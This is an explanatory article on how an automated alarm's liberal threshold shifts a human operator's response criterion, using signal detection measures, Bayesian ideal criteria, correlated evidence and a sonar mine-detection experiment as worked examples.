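# How a Liberal Automated Alarm Shifts the Human Operator's Response Criterion

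## Signal detection measures and the liberal alarm

An automated alarm monitors a stream of data and alerts a person, the operator, when the data point to a particular event, such as two aircraft on converging paths or a mine on the seabed. The operator usually has some view of the same situation and makes the final decision. Every alarm makes errors, and its designer has to choose which kind it will make more often. Many designers prefer false alarms to missed events. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, is a statistical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, and it can be used to measure how the designer's choice affects the operator. It measures how well people can tell an event from a non-event separately from how readily they report one, whereas ordinary accuracy scores combine the two.

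### Four outcomes and two rates

The theory applies to any task with two possible states. By convention, the state of interest is called the signal (there is a mine) and the other is called noise (there are only rocks and sand). A detector, whether human or machine, answers "signal" or "noise", so every trial ends in one of four ways. When the signal is present, answering "signal" is a hit and answering "noise" is a miss. When there is only noise, answering "signal" is a false alarm and answering "noise" is a correct rejection.

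The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to describe a detector's performance. The hit rate is the share of signal trials on which the detector indicates a signal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise trials on which it does. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, so it adds no information.

The running example is a simulated sonar aid that Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) gave to volunteers in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias …*. The aid drew a rectangle around anything on a sonar image that looked like a mine, and half of the images contained one. At one setting, the aid missed 5 of 50 mines and marked 12 of 50 empty images, which gives a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24. At the other, it missed 11 mines and marked 6 empty images (0.78 and 0.12). Both settings were right on 83 images in 100, so percent correct does not distinguish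 them, although the first produced twice as many false alarms and fewer than half as many misses.

### Sensitivity, criterion and the ROC curve

Suppose each trial gives the detector a single quantity of evidence, such as how mine-like a shape looks. Signals produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies from trial to trial, and a half-buried mine can produce less than a rock that happens to be shaped like a mine. Plotted as frequencies, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the signal curve to the right of the noise curve. The detector reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some cutoff. The hit rate is the share of the signal curve to the right of the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the noise curve to the right of it. Because the curves overlap, moving the cutoff to the left raises both rates.

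Two formulas recover this picture from the observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A detector with a d′ of 0 cannot tell signal from noise. The response criterion, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the peaks. A detector with a negative c is liberal, meaning it tends to respond "signal", and one with a positive c is conservative.

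Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses a memory test for faces to show why both d′ and c are necessary. One person correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but accepts half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they distinguish old faces from new ones equally well, even though their scores averaged over old and new faces are 84% and 74% correct. They differ in c, which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second, who is more willing to say "old".

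By the same arithmetic, the sonar aid's d′ at its liberal setting is 1.28 + 0.71, or 1.99, and its c is −0.29. At its conservative setting, d′ is 1.95 and c is +0.20. The aid's sensitivity is nearly the same at both settings, but its cutoff differs by about half a standard deviation.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the difference between a change in criterion and a change in sensitivity. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff at a fixed sensitivity. When d′ is 2, a false-alarm rate of 0.02 corresponds to a hit rate of 0.50, 0.16 to 0.84, and 0.50 to 0.98. A detector that becomes more liberal moves up and to the right along its curve, while one that becomes more sensitive moves to a different curve, closer to the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

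All this assumes that the two bell curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that if they are not, d′ changes when the cutoff moves, even though the overlap between the curves stays the same. Testing the assumption requires confidence ratings, which yield several points on the ROC curve, while yes/no answers yield only one. Most of the calculations below use yes/no answers, so a small change in d′ alongside a large change in c calls for some caution.

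Beta (β), an older measure of bias, expresses the cutoff as a likelihood ratio, the height of the signal curve at the cutoff divided by the height of the noise curve there. A β of 1 is neutral, and anything below 1 is liberal. Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with a d′ of 2 and a cutoff half a standard deviation to the left of the midpoint. The signal curve has a height of 0.1295 there and the noise curve 0.3521, so β is 0.37. With equal-variance normal curves, ln β = c × d′, which in this case gives −0.5 × 2 = −1, the natural logarithm of 0.37.

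### Why designers choose a liberal threshold

The aid has a cutoff too. To keep the two apart, "threshold" here always means the aid's cutoff and "criterion" the human's.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting …*, observe that designers typically set the threshold low because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. An unnecessary alert distracts a pilot for some seconds, while a missed conflict may lead to the loss of the aircraft. In one of their experiments the alert had a hit rate of 0.91 and a false-alarm rate of 0.47, which they considered closer to operational practice than equal numbers of misses and false alarms. According to Knocton and colleagues, the same reasoning applies to mine detection, though navies do not release the settings of their real systems.

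The trade can be put into a formula. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard result for a detector working alone. Where p is the base rate, the proportion of cases that are signals, the best cutoff is

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

with each cost measured against the correct answer in the same situation. If half of the cases are signals, the first bracket equals 1 and costs alone decide. A miss twice as costly as a false alarm calls for a β of 0.5. The sonar aid at its liberal setting has a β of about 0.56, so it suits a designer who thinks a miss roughly 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

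Rare signals, by contrast, raise the optimal threshold. If only one case in a hundred is a signal, the first bracket is 99, and the same threshold makes sense only if a miss is about 175 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for a naval mine. But it is a much stronger assumption than that misses are worse than false alarms, and a designer who tunes an aid on a test set that is half signals may make it without noticing.

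The positive predictive value, which is the probability that a signal is present when the aid sounds, also depends on the base rate. With 100 signals and 100 noise cases, the aid with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24 sounds for 90 signals and 24 noise cases, so 79% of its alarms are true. With 100 signals in 10,000 cases, it still sounds for 90 signals but also for 2,376 of the 9,900 noise cases, so under 4% of its alarms are true, even though its d′ and threshold are unchanged. The probability that no signal is present when the aid is silent rises from 88% in the first case to 99.9% in the second.

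A lower false-alarm rate helps less than one might hope. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a hypothetical cargo screener with the same hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of only 0.05. Among 10,100 items, 100 of them dangerous, it raises 90 true alarms and 500 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 15%. Developers tend to consider such a system good because they judge it by its hit and false-alarm rates, but the people who open the boxes find that about 85 of every 100 alarms are false.

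Raja Parasuraman and P. A. Hancock took the point further with collision warnings for cars, in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). They assumed a d′ of 5, far higher than most real aids achieve, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. With one impending collision per thousand traffic events, 1 alarm in 6 is true, and with one per ten thousand, 1 in 50. At the lower collision rate, loosening the threshold to catch 99.9% of collisions instead of 99.2% reduces the share of true alarms to 1 in 286.

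Alarms in real use show the same pattern. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), a guide written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites an estimate that 62% of alerts for converging aircraft and 91% of low-altitude warnings required no action from the controller when aircraft were in the cruise phase of flight. These figures include both false alarms in the strict sense and nuisance alarms, in which the aircraft did cross the alarm's limit but nobody needed to respond. The difference may not matter much to a controller, and frequent alarms of either kind can lead to distrust.

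### Measuring the operator's shift

An operator with an aid makes decisions in two situations, one where the alarm has sounded and one where it has stayed silent. The counts below are invented. The liberal sonar aid is now given 100 signal trials and 100 noise trials, and it sounds on 90 of the signal trials and 24 of the noise trials. The operator then looks at the image and decides whether a signal is present.

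| Trials | Operator says "signal" on signal trials | Operator says "signal" on noise trials | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an alarm | 83 of 90 (0.92) | 13 of 24 (0.54) | 1.32 | −0.76 |
| After silence | 3 of 10 (0.30) | 3 of 76 (0.04) | 1.23 | +1.14 |
| All trials | 86 of 100 (0.86) | 16 of 100 (0.16) | 2.07 | −0.04 |

The criterion, c, after an alarm is calculated from only the trials on which the aid sounded. The hit rate of 0.92 has a z of 1.42, and the false-alarm rate of 0.54 has a z of 0.10. Minus half their sum gives a c of −0.76, which is clearly liberal. After silence, the two z values are −0.52 and −1.76, so c is +1.14, which is strongly conservative. The operator's criterion therefore shifts by 1.9 standard deviations depending on whether the aid sounds.

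None of this appears in the bottom row. The overall criterion there is −0.04, which is effectively neutral, even though the operator says "signal" on 54% of noise trials when the alarm sounds and on 4% when it does not. Suppose that the same operator, working alone, had a d′ of 1.3 and a neutral criterion, and so made 74 hits and 26 false alarms. A researcher who compared only the overall figures would find that c had moved from 0 to −0.04 and might conclude that the liberal alarm had no effect on bias.

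The overall criterion measures the bias of the operator's final decisions, which is what matters when counting missed mines and wasted searches. The separate criteria after an alarm and after silence describe how the operator uses the aid, and the ideal distance between them depends on how informative the aid is. They do not show how the operator reaches a decision. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, note that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will produce different criteria in the two situations, whether or not they deliberately demand more evidence after silence.

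The overall d′ needs similar care. Within each row the operator separates signal from noise with a d′ of about 1.3, but over all trials the figure is about 2.1. The operator's eyesight has not improved. The aid has already sorted the trials into a group that holds most of the signals and a group that holds most of the noise, and the operator is lenient with one and strict with the other. The overall rates are weighted averages of the rates in the two groups, with different weights for signals and for noise:

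overall hit rate = 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.86

overall false-alarm rate = 0.24 × 0.54 + 0.76 × 0.04 = 0.16

An operator who never looked at the images and only repeated the aid's answers would have the aid's own scores, an overall d′ of 1.99 and an overall c of −0.29. Meyer and Kuchar therefore treat the overall figure as the effective sensitivity of human and aid together. When a study finds that d′ rose with an aid, the rise may come entirely from the aid.

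The practical reason to prefer c to β is that β depends on sensitivity, which usually differs between aided and unaided work. For an operator whose c is −0.3 both with and without the aid, β is 0.68 at a d′ of 1.3 and 0.53 at a d′ of 2.1. Judged by β alone, the operator would seem to have become more liberal, even though the cutoff stayed the same distance from the midpoint. β is still the natural scale for working out the best cutoff, since costs and base rates determine its optimal value directly. Labels in published work also need checking. Knocton and colleagues, for example, give the formula for c but call it β.

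Small counts can also leave c without a usable value. If the operator had made no false alarms in the 76 noise trials without an alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 0 and its z-score would be minus infinity. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each of the four cells (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), which adds 1 to the number of signal trials and 1 to the number of noise trials. The false-alarm rate then becomes 0.5/77, the hit rate becomes 3.5/11, and c after silence is 1.48. Those who favour this correction apply it to every table, even when no rate is extreme, so that all conditions are treated the same way. On the original counts, it changes the criterion only slightly, from −0.76 to −0.74 after an alarm and from 1.14 to 1.08 after silence.

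Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d′*, tested this correction on simulated experiments of 20 to 400 trials, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings. The common alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. Adding 0.5 to every cell usually gave the less biased estimate of d′ and always erred by underestimating it, while the alternative could err in either direction. Both corrections did worse as the criterion moved away from neutral, and an operator's criteria after an alarm and after silence tend not to be neutral. A liberal aid adds to the difficulty because it misses so few signals, which leaves few trials for estimating the hit rate after silence. In the table above, that rate rests on ten trials, and a single different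 answer would move it by ten percentage points.

Studies of alarms often describe the operator's behaviour using two terms from outside signal detection theory, compliance and reliance, which Meyer (2004) distinguished in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting on the aid's alarms, and reliance means accepting its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. One way to measure them is to count how often the operator agrees with the aid, as Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) did in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In the table, the operator agrees with 96 of 114 alarms and 80 of 86 silences. These shares depend on how often the aid is right as well as on the operator's criteria, so they cannot be used in place of c.

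## How an ideal operator adjusts to a liberal alarm

A signal is more likely after an alarm than after silence, so it is sensible for an operator to demand less evidence after an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the right distance between the two criteria. That distance is a standard for judging real operators, and it shows how much of the aid's bias a fully rational operator would pass on.

### Two detectors in sequence

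Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories as systems with two detectors, an automated monitor and a human operator, each watching a separate noisy channel. The noise in the two channels is partly correlated, so noise that misleads the monitor will often mislead the operator too. The monitor decides first. If it raises an alarm, the operator may examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act.

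Robinson and Sorkin described the operator's part of this sequence in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection*, also from 1985. As Bartlett and McCarley explain the model, the operator chooses a fairly liberal criterion if the aid has sounded and a fairly conservative one if it has not. The aid's answer changes only the criterion, not the operator's view of the evidence or their d′. Bartlett and McCarley call this the usual account of how people work with yes/no aids.

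### The best criterion after an alarm and after silence

The best β for a detector working alone depends on the odds against a signal and on how serious misses and false alarms are. The aid's output changes only the odds.

Take 100 signal trials and 100 noise trials, so that the odds against a signal start at 1. The liberal sonar aid sounds on 90 of the signal trials and 24 of the noise trials. Once it has sounded, the odds against a signal are 24 to 90, or 0.27. It stays silent on 10 signal trials and 76 noise trials, so after silence the odds against a signal are 76 to 10, or 7.6. In general, where p is the base rate, U is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, and H and F are the aid's hit and false-alarm rates:

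β after an alarm = U × [(1 − p) / p] × [F / H]

β after silence = U × [(1 − p) / p] × [(1 − F) / (1 − H)]

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) write the same rule more compactly. They take the formula for a person working alone and replace the base rate with the probability of a signal given an alarm (the positive predictive value) or given no alarm.

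The cutoff's position on the evidence scale is the natural logarithm of β divided by the operator's own d′. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case where the operator and the aid both have a d′ of 1, the aid's c is −0.3, signals are as common as noise, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the aid, the best β is 0.5, which puts the cutoff at −0.693. The aid has a hit rate of 0.788 and a false-alarm rate of 0.421. After an alarm, β falls to 0.5 × 0.421/0.788, or 0.267, and the cutoff moves to −1.321. After silence, β rises to 0.5 × 0.579/0.212, or 1.37, and the cutoff moves to +0.313.

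The alarm therefore moves the cutoff by about 0.63, and silence moves it by about 1.01. Silence has the larger effect because an aid with a liberal threshold sounds on many noise trials, which makes its alarm weak evidence of a signal, but rarely stays silent when a signal is present, which makes its silence strong evidence of noise. With a neutral threshold the two shifts would be equal, and with a conservative one the alarm would move the cutoff more. An operator who follows a liberal aid's alarms but largely ignores its silence gives more weight to the weaker evidence.

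The distance between the two values of ln β has a simple form:

ln β after silence − ln β after an alarm = ln [H(1 − F) / F(1 − H)]

The right distance on this scale depends only on the aid, not on the base rate, the costs or the operator's own ability. On the scale of c it also depends on the operator, because the conversion divides by their d′, so a weaker operator should move further. The invented operator of the previous section had a d′ of about 1.3 and criteria of −0.76 after an alarm and +1.14 after silence. With equal costs, and signals and non-signals equally common, that operator's ideal criteria are −1.02 and +1.56. The operator moved in the right direction but covered only about three quarters of the distance. Most experiments find this kind of shortfall, which is called a sluggish criterion.

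The base rate and the relative severity of the two errors move both criteria together. If only one case in a hundred is a signal and the two errors are equally bad, under 4% of the liberal aid's alarms are true, and the best β after an alarm is 26.4. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 would then need a c of +2.18 and would dismiss about 92% of the true alarms. This would be the right choice, because accepting more of them would mean accepting an even larger number of false ones. An operator who seems to distrust an alarm may therefore be judging the odds accurately. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, however, that ratio cancels the base rate and the ideal β after an alarm returns to 0.27.

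### What the derivation assumes

Meyer and Kuchar list six assumptions. The operator has the same payoffs as the organisation. Those payoffs do not depend on whether the aid sounded. The evidence follows normal distributions with equal variance, and an alarm does not change those distributions. Events are independent over time. The operator's evidence and the aid's are uncorrelated given the true state. Every decision is yes or no.

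Several of these assumptions are doubtful in practice. If managers blame a controller more for a miss after an alarm than for a miss after silence, the controller has good reason to accept nearly every alarm, and that criterion is ideal for the controller but not for the organisation. An alarm may also change how carefully people look. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) whose data suggested that people may operate on different ROC curves with and without an alert. If so, d′ changes along with the criterion, and comparing the two criteria shows only part of the alarm's effect.

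The operator must also know the aid's hit and false-alarm rates and the base rate. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens without that knowledge, using a model in which each decision maker in a chain sees some private evidence and all earlier answers. The second decision maker does not know how biased the first is and assumes that the first has the same beliefs and equally good evidence. The first's bias therefore does not change how the second interprets an answer, but it still affects the second's decisions by changing how often each answer arrives.

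### Hit and false-alarm rates for the team

The team's rates are the weighted averages from the previous section, written for any aid:

team hit rate = H × (operator's hit rate after an alarm) + (1 − H) × (operator's hit rate after silence)

team false-alarm rate = F × (operator's false-alarm rate after an alarm) + (1 − F) × (operator's false-alarm rate after silence)

The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley has a misprint in the second formula, where the weight on the last term should be one minus the aid's false-alarm rate. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement hosted by the American Psychological Association, has the correct version. It also gives the operator's own hit rate at criterion c as Φ(d′/2 − c) and false-alarm rate as Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

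In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the operator alone has a hit rate of 0.884 and a false-alarm rate of 0.577. With the aid and the two ideal cutoffs, the hit rate is 0.883 and the false-alarm rate is 0.455. Nearly all of the benefit is fewer false alarms. The overall criterion moves from −0.69 to −0.54, so the operator becomes less liberal when working with a liberal aid. The operator was already liberal when working alone because misses were heavily penalized and their own evidence was poor. With better information, they don't need to be as liberal.

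Giving an operator a liberal aid can therefore move the overall criterion in the opposite direction from making an existing aid more liberal.

### One aid at two thresholds

Comparing the conservative and liberal settings of the sonar aid isolates the effect of its threshold, because the settings differ in c (+0.20 and −0.29) but hardly at all in d′. The operator has a d′ of 1.5. Signals are as common as noise and misses are as bad as false alarms, so the operator would use a neutral criterion when working alone.

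At the conservative setting, the ideal operator's criterion is −1.25 after an alarm and +0.92 after silence. At the liberal setting, both criteria are higher, at −0.88 and +1.35. The ideal operator demands more evidence before reporting a signal in both cases, because a liberal aid's alarms are weaker evidence of a signal and its silence is stronger evidence that there is none. In Meyer's terms, compliance should fall and reliance should rise.

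Even so, the team becomes slightly more liberal. Its hit rate rises from 0.857 to 0.881 and its false-alarm rate from 0.124 to 0.146, so its overall criterion moves from +0.04 to −0.06. This happens because the aid now sounds on 57% of trials instead of 45%, and the operator is always more lenient after an alarm than after silence. The operator's stricter criteria offset most of this effect, but not all.

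The transfer ratio, a convenient but not standard measure, is the change in the operator's overall criterion divided by the change in the aid's c. Here it is −0.107 divided by −0.489, or 0.22, so about a fifth of the aid's change in bias reaches the ideal operator's final decisions. Bringing the overall criterion back to exactly neutral would reduce accuracy, since each of the operator's criteria is already at the point where any further shift would add more errors of one kind than it removed of the other.

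Other ways of using the aid give quite different ratios. Each pair of figures in the table is the team's hit rate and false-alarm rate, with the overall c in brackets.

| How the operator uses the aid | Conservative setting | Liberal setting | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.773 / 0.227 (0) | 0.773 / 0.227 (0) | 0 |
| Ideal criteria for each setting | 0.857 / 0.124 (+0.04) | 0.881 / 0.146 (−0.06) | 0.22 |
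| Fixed criteria of −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.829 / 0.141 (+0.06) | 0.865 / 0.177 (−0.09) | 0.30 |
| Criteria ideal for the conservative setting, at both settings | 0.857 / 0.124 (+0.04) | 0.923 / 0.202 (−0.29) | 0.69 |
| Repeats the aid's answers | 0.780 / 0.120 (+0.20) | 0.900 / 0.240 (−0.29) | 1 |
| "Signal" if either detector indicates one | 0.950 / 0.319 (−0.59) | 0.977 / 0.412 (−0.89) | 0.62 |
| "Signal" only if both detectors indicate one | 0.603 / 0.027 (+0.83) | 0.696 / 0.054 (+0.55) | 0.58 |

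The operator in the fourth row started with perfect criteria and kept them when the aid's threshold was loosened, as might happen if nobody announced the new setting. The second decision maker in the model of Seo and colleagues is in much the same position. Keeping the old criteria raises the ratio from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Most of the ideal operator's resistance to the aid's bias therefore depends on noticing that the meaning of an alarm has changed.

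The operator in the third row also fails to adjust to the new setting, but gives the aid so little weight to begin with that the ratio is only 0.30, not far from the ideal. Because two faults can partly cancel out in this way, ratios observed in experiments that vary the threshold need to be read alongside the separate criteria after an alarm and after silence.

### When the combination rule reverses the bias

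The last two rows of the table use rules that Bartlett and McCarley attribute to Pollack and Madans (1964). The operator decides as if alone, and a fixed rule then combines that answer with the aid's. Under the either-detector rule, the final answer is "signal" if the operator or the aid indicates one. Under the both-detectors rule, it is "signal" only if both do. If the operator's and the aid's errors are independent, their error rates can be multiplied. With the liberal setting, both miss on 0.10 × 0.227 of signal trials, so the either-detector rule gives a hit rate of 0.977. Both raise a false alarm on 0.24 × 0.227 of trials without a signal, so the both-detectors rule gives a false-alarm rate of 0.054.

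The either-detector and both-detectors rules are extreme forms of the contingent criterion model. An operator following the either-detector rule accepts every alarm and uses their ordinary judgement when the aid is silent, so their criterion after an alarm is as liberal as possible. Under the both-detectors rule, the operator examines only the cases the aid has marked, like a customs officer who opens only flagged boxes. Their criterion after silence is so strict that no amount of evidence could meet it.

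With the same liberal aid and the same operator, who was neutral alone, the overall criterion is −0.89 under the first of these habits and +0.55 under the second. So a liberal alarm can produce strongly liberal final decisions or clearly conservative ones, and the aid's threshold alone is not enough to predict which. Yet the transfer ratio is about 0.6 under both habits, because loosening the aid's threshold moves the team in the liberal direction either way. The ratio measures the effect of changing the threshold, not whether the final decisions are liberal or conservative.

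Neither rule uses the information well. At the liberal setting, the either-detector rule is right on 78% of trials and the both-detectors rule on 82%, compared with 87% for the ideal operator and 83% for the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar cite a similar general result. If every member of a team makes the best use of what it has, letting the last member see the earlier answer as well as its own evidence is always at least as good as having the members decide separately and combining their answers afterward.

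### Choosing the aid's threshold for the team

Designers usually set the aid's threshold to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the aid alone. Sorkin and Woods concluded that this setting will not give the best performance for the aid and operator together, and that their joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy.

In the sonar example, the aid alone is equally accurate at either setting, so a designer who tested it without an operator would have no reason to prefer one. If the operator examines only the marked cases, the team is right on 79% of trials at the conservative setting and 82% at the liberal one. The liberal setting is better here because the operator can reject false alarms but cannot recover misses. If the operator accepts every alarm and also searches the unmarked cases, the conservative setting is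 better, with 82% correct compared with 78% at the liberal setting. For the ideal operator, the choice hardly matters (86.6% at the conservative setting and 86.8% at the liberal one).

Sorkin and Woods also warned that a system may be limited to a narrow range of detection and error rates. An operator who never looks at unmarked cases cannot raise the team's hit rate above the aid's, however lenient they are with alarms. Sorkin and Woods recommended adjusting the aid to the operator's workload and expected large gains. A busy operator is presumably more likely to skip the unmarked cases, so the figures above would favour a liberal setting.

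Wickens and Colcombe draw a less favourable lesson from the same analysis. They summarise Sorkin and Woods as showing that the team may outperform the human alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is relatively low. This limit cannot apply to an ideal operator with attention to spare, who could always ignore the aid and so should never do worse with it than without it. It must come from a constraint on the operator, such as a workload that leaves no time to check each alarm properly.

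Seo and colleagues provide a further argument for a liberal first detector. They found that when two decision makers have equally noisy evidence, the final decisions are best if the first acts as if rare events were more common than they are and the second acts as if they were even rarer. For rare signals, this means a liberal aid followed by a conservative human. The result assumes that the second decision maker does not know the first one's bias, so it fits an operator who has never learned how the aid is set better than one who has.

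### Correlated evidence

All the figures for the sonar team assume that the operator and the aid err independently. In real systems, both often use data from the same scene, and a rock shaped like a mine may cause both to err. Douer and Meyer point out that some correlation is to be expected, and that two perfectly correlated sources would be redundant.

To see how much this matters, suppose for a moment that the aid passed on its full evidence and not just an alarm. If the noise in the two sources has correlation r, and both are normal with equal variance, the best possible sensitivity is

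d′ = √[(d′H² + d′A² − 2r × d′H × d′A) / (1 − r²)]

where d′H is the human's sensitivity and d′A is the aid's. With values of 1.5 and 1.99, the ceiling is 2.49 if the noise is independent and 2.07 if the correlation is 0.5. The aid alone has 1.99, so at a correlation of 0.5 the operator adds almost nothing. At about 0.75 the operator adds nothing at all. These are upper limits, and an aid that gives only yes/no answers would leave the team below them.

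In the liberal sonar example, an operator who shares evidence with the aid should still shift about as much after an alarm, and more after silence. With a correlation of 0.5, the ideal cutoff after an alarm is −0.89, almost the same as with independent noise, and the ideal cutoff after silence rises from +1.35 to +1.71. If a mine were present and looked very mine-like to the operator, the aid would probably have sounded, because it is subject to much of the same noise. Its silence is therefore a reason to discount the operator's own strong impression. The correlation does reduce what the team can achieve in this example.

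Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how people perform when their information is correlated with the alarm's. Participants and an automated alarm monitored a system for abnormal states while the participants did an easy or a difficult tracking task. The information available to the participant and the alarm was independent, partly independent or dependent. The team's sensitivity fell as the information became more dependent. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif thought were probably closer to real life.

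More recent theory on AI advisers reaches similar conclusions. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) derives a limit on the correlation between the human's and the AI's errors. Above that limit, no method of combining their answers by confidence can beat the better of the two. If each is right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.8, and it falls towards zero as both approach perfect accuracy. The formula is exact only for detectors that are barely better than chance, so 0.8 is a rough guide.

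*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers a person who doesn't know that their evidence overlaps with the AI's and treats agreement with the AI as independent confirmation. This person counts the shared evidence twice. In the model, the expected loss has an extra term proportional to the overlap, and with enough overlap the person using the AI does worse than the AI would alone.

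### How much a binary aid can add

Meyer and Kuchar found that the gains from combining a human with a yes/no aid are often small, even when the operator is ideal and the two have independent evidence. They calculated the highest d′ that the pair can reach with the best threshold for the aid and the best criteria for the human. If both have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. They could reach 1.41 if the human saw the aid's full evidence, so reducing that evidence to a yes or a no loses about a quarter of the possible gain. A human with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 0.5 can reach about 1.08. With an aid whose d′ is 2, the same human can reach about 2.06, which is barely better than the aid alone.

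They also offer an approximation that accounts for 99.7% of the variance in their computed values:

highest team d′ ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A)

For the sonar aid and an operator with a d′ of 1.5, this gives about 2.3. The exact figure for the ideal operator at the liberal setting is 2.23. The difference comes partly from approximation error and partly from the aid's threshold, which is not quite the best for the team.

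Giving the aid the wrong weight can reduce performance by more than the aid could have improved it. Meyer and Kuchar measure the weight by dividing the actual distance between the operator's two values of ln β by the ideal distance. The operator trusts the aid too little if this ratio is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. As the ratio approaches 0, the team performs like the human alone, and as it becomes very large, the team performs like the aid alone.

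When the two detectors are about equally good, shifting too little or too far does little harm. With the liberal sonar aid, an operator who shifts by 45% of the ideal distance still reaches a d′ of 2.03, and one who shifts by twice the ideal distance reaches 2.10. Errors do more harm when the detectors are unequal. The human with a d′ of 1 and the aid with 0.5, set to a neutral threshold, can reach at most 1.08 together. If the human shifts three times as far as they should, the team's d′ falls to 0.88, below the 1 that the human would reach alone. With an aid whose d′ is 2, the danger is trusting it too little. A human who shifts half as far as they should brings the team to 1.86, below the 2 that the aid would reach alone.

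These calculations count only correct and incorrect decisions. Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that an aid may also reduce the effort of monitoring or help an experienced operator keep track of a situation, and either benefit might justify an aid that does not improve d′. Where detection is the only purpose, they advise designers to consider letting the better of the two detectors work alone.

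## Experiments that change only the alarm's threshold

When the aid's threshold changes, an ideal operator's responses shift partly with it, and those of an operator who doesn't notice the change may shift much more. To find out what people do, an experiment has to move the threshold without changing how well the aid tells signal from noise. If the liberal aid is also worse at telling them apart, people have a good reason to disregard it apart from its bias.

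### The sonar experiment

The two settings of the sonar aid in the running example come from an experiment of this kind. Knocton and colleagues recruited 70 adults at Dalhousie University. Their mean age was 20, and none had experience of mine detection. Each played a naval commander checking sonar images from an unmanned submarine for mines. The researchers had inserted the mines digitally. Participants clicked on the spot where they saw a mine or on a box labelled "no mine". A click counted as a hit only if it fell inside a 50-pixel square around the mine.

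After a training block with feedback, participants completed two unaided blocks of 50 trials and two aided blocks of 100, all without feedback. One aided block used the conservative setting (a false-alarm rate of 0.12) and the other used the liberal one (0.24). The order varied between participants. All participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that its number of false alarms could change. Before each aided block, the researchers told one group whether the setting was high or low and what false-alarm rate to expect. The other group had to work this out for themselves.

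The uninformed group became more liberal with the liberal aid. Its mean bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01, a statistically significant drop, where a lower number means a greater readiness to report a mine. The informed group's bias fell only from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. The aid's c changed by 0.49, so the transfer ratios are about 0.22 for the uninformed group and 0.06 for the informed group.

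Participants were right on 70% of trials in the first unaided block, 84% in the second, 81% with the conservative aid and 82% with the liberal one. Whether the aid helped depends on which unaided block is the baseline. Knocton and colleagues mainly use the second, because participants may still have been learning the task during the first. Compared with the second block, sensitivity and participants' confidence in their own ability were both significantly lower with the liberal aid. The aid alone would have been right on 83% of trials, so at either setting the team did slightly worse than the aid or the practised human alone. An ideal operator who scored 84% alone would reach about 90% with the liberal aid if the two made independent errors.

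The bias figures are labeled β but are values of c, and they are surprisingly high. Someone with a c of 1.12 who is right on 81% of trials must have a hit rate of about 0.63 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.005. That is one false alarm in every four blocks, even though the participants were novices and their aid marked at least six empty images per block. The high values may be partly due to the scoring rule, which did not count a click on the wrong part of an image with a mine as a hit.

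The conversion to z-scores may also be responsible. The researchers used the inverse complementary error function, which gives z only after rescaling. They do not say how they rescaled it. If they left out a factor of √2, the transfer ratios would be 0.32 and 0.09, but the true criteria would be even higher. The direction of the shift and the difference between the groups are more trustworthy than their exact sizes.

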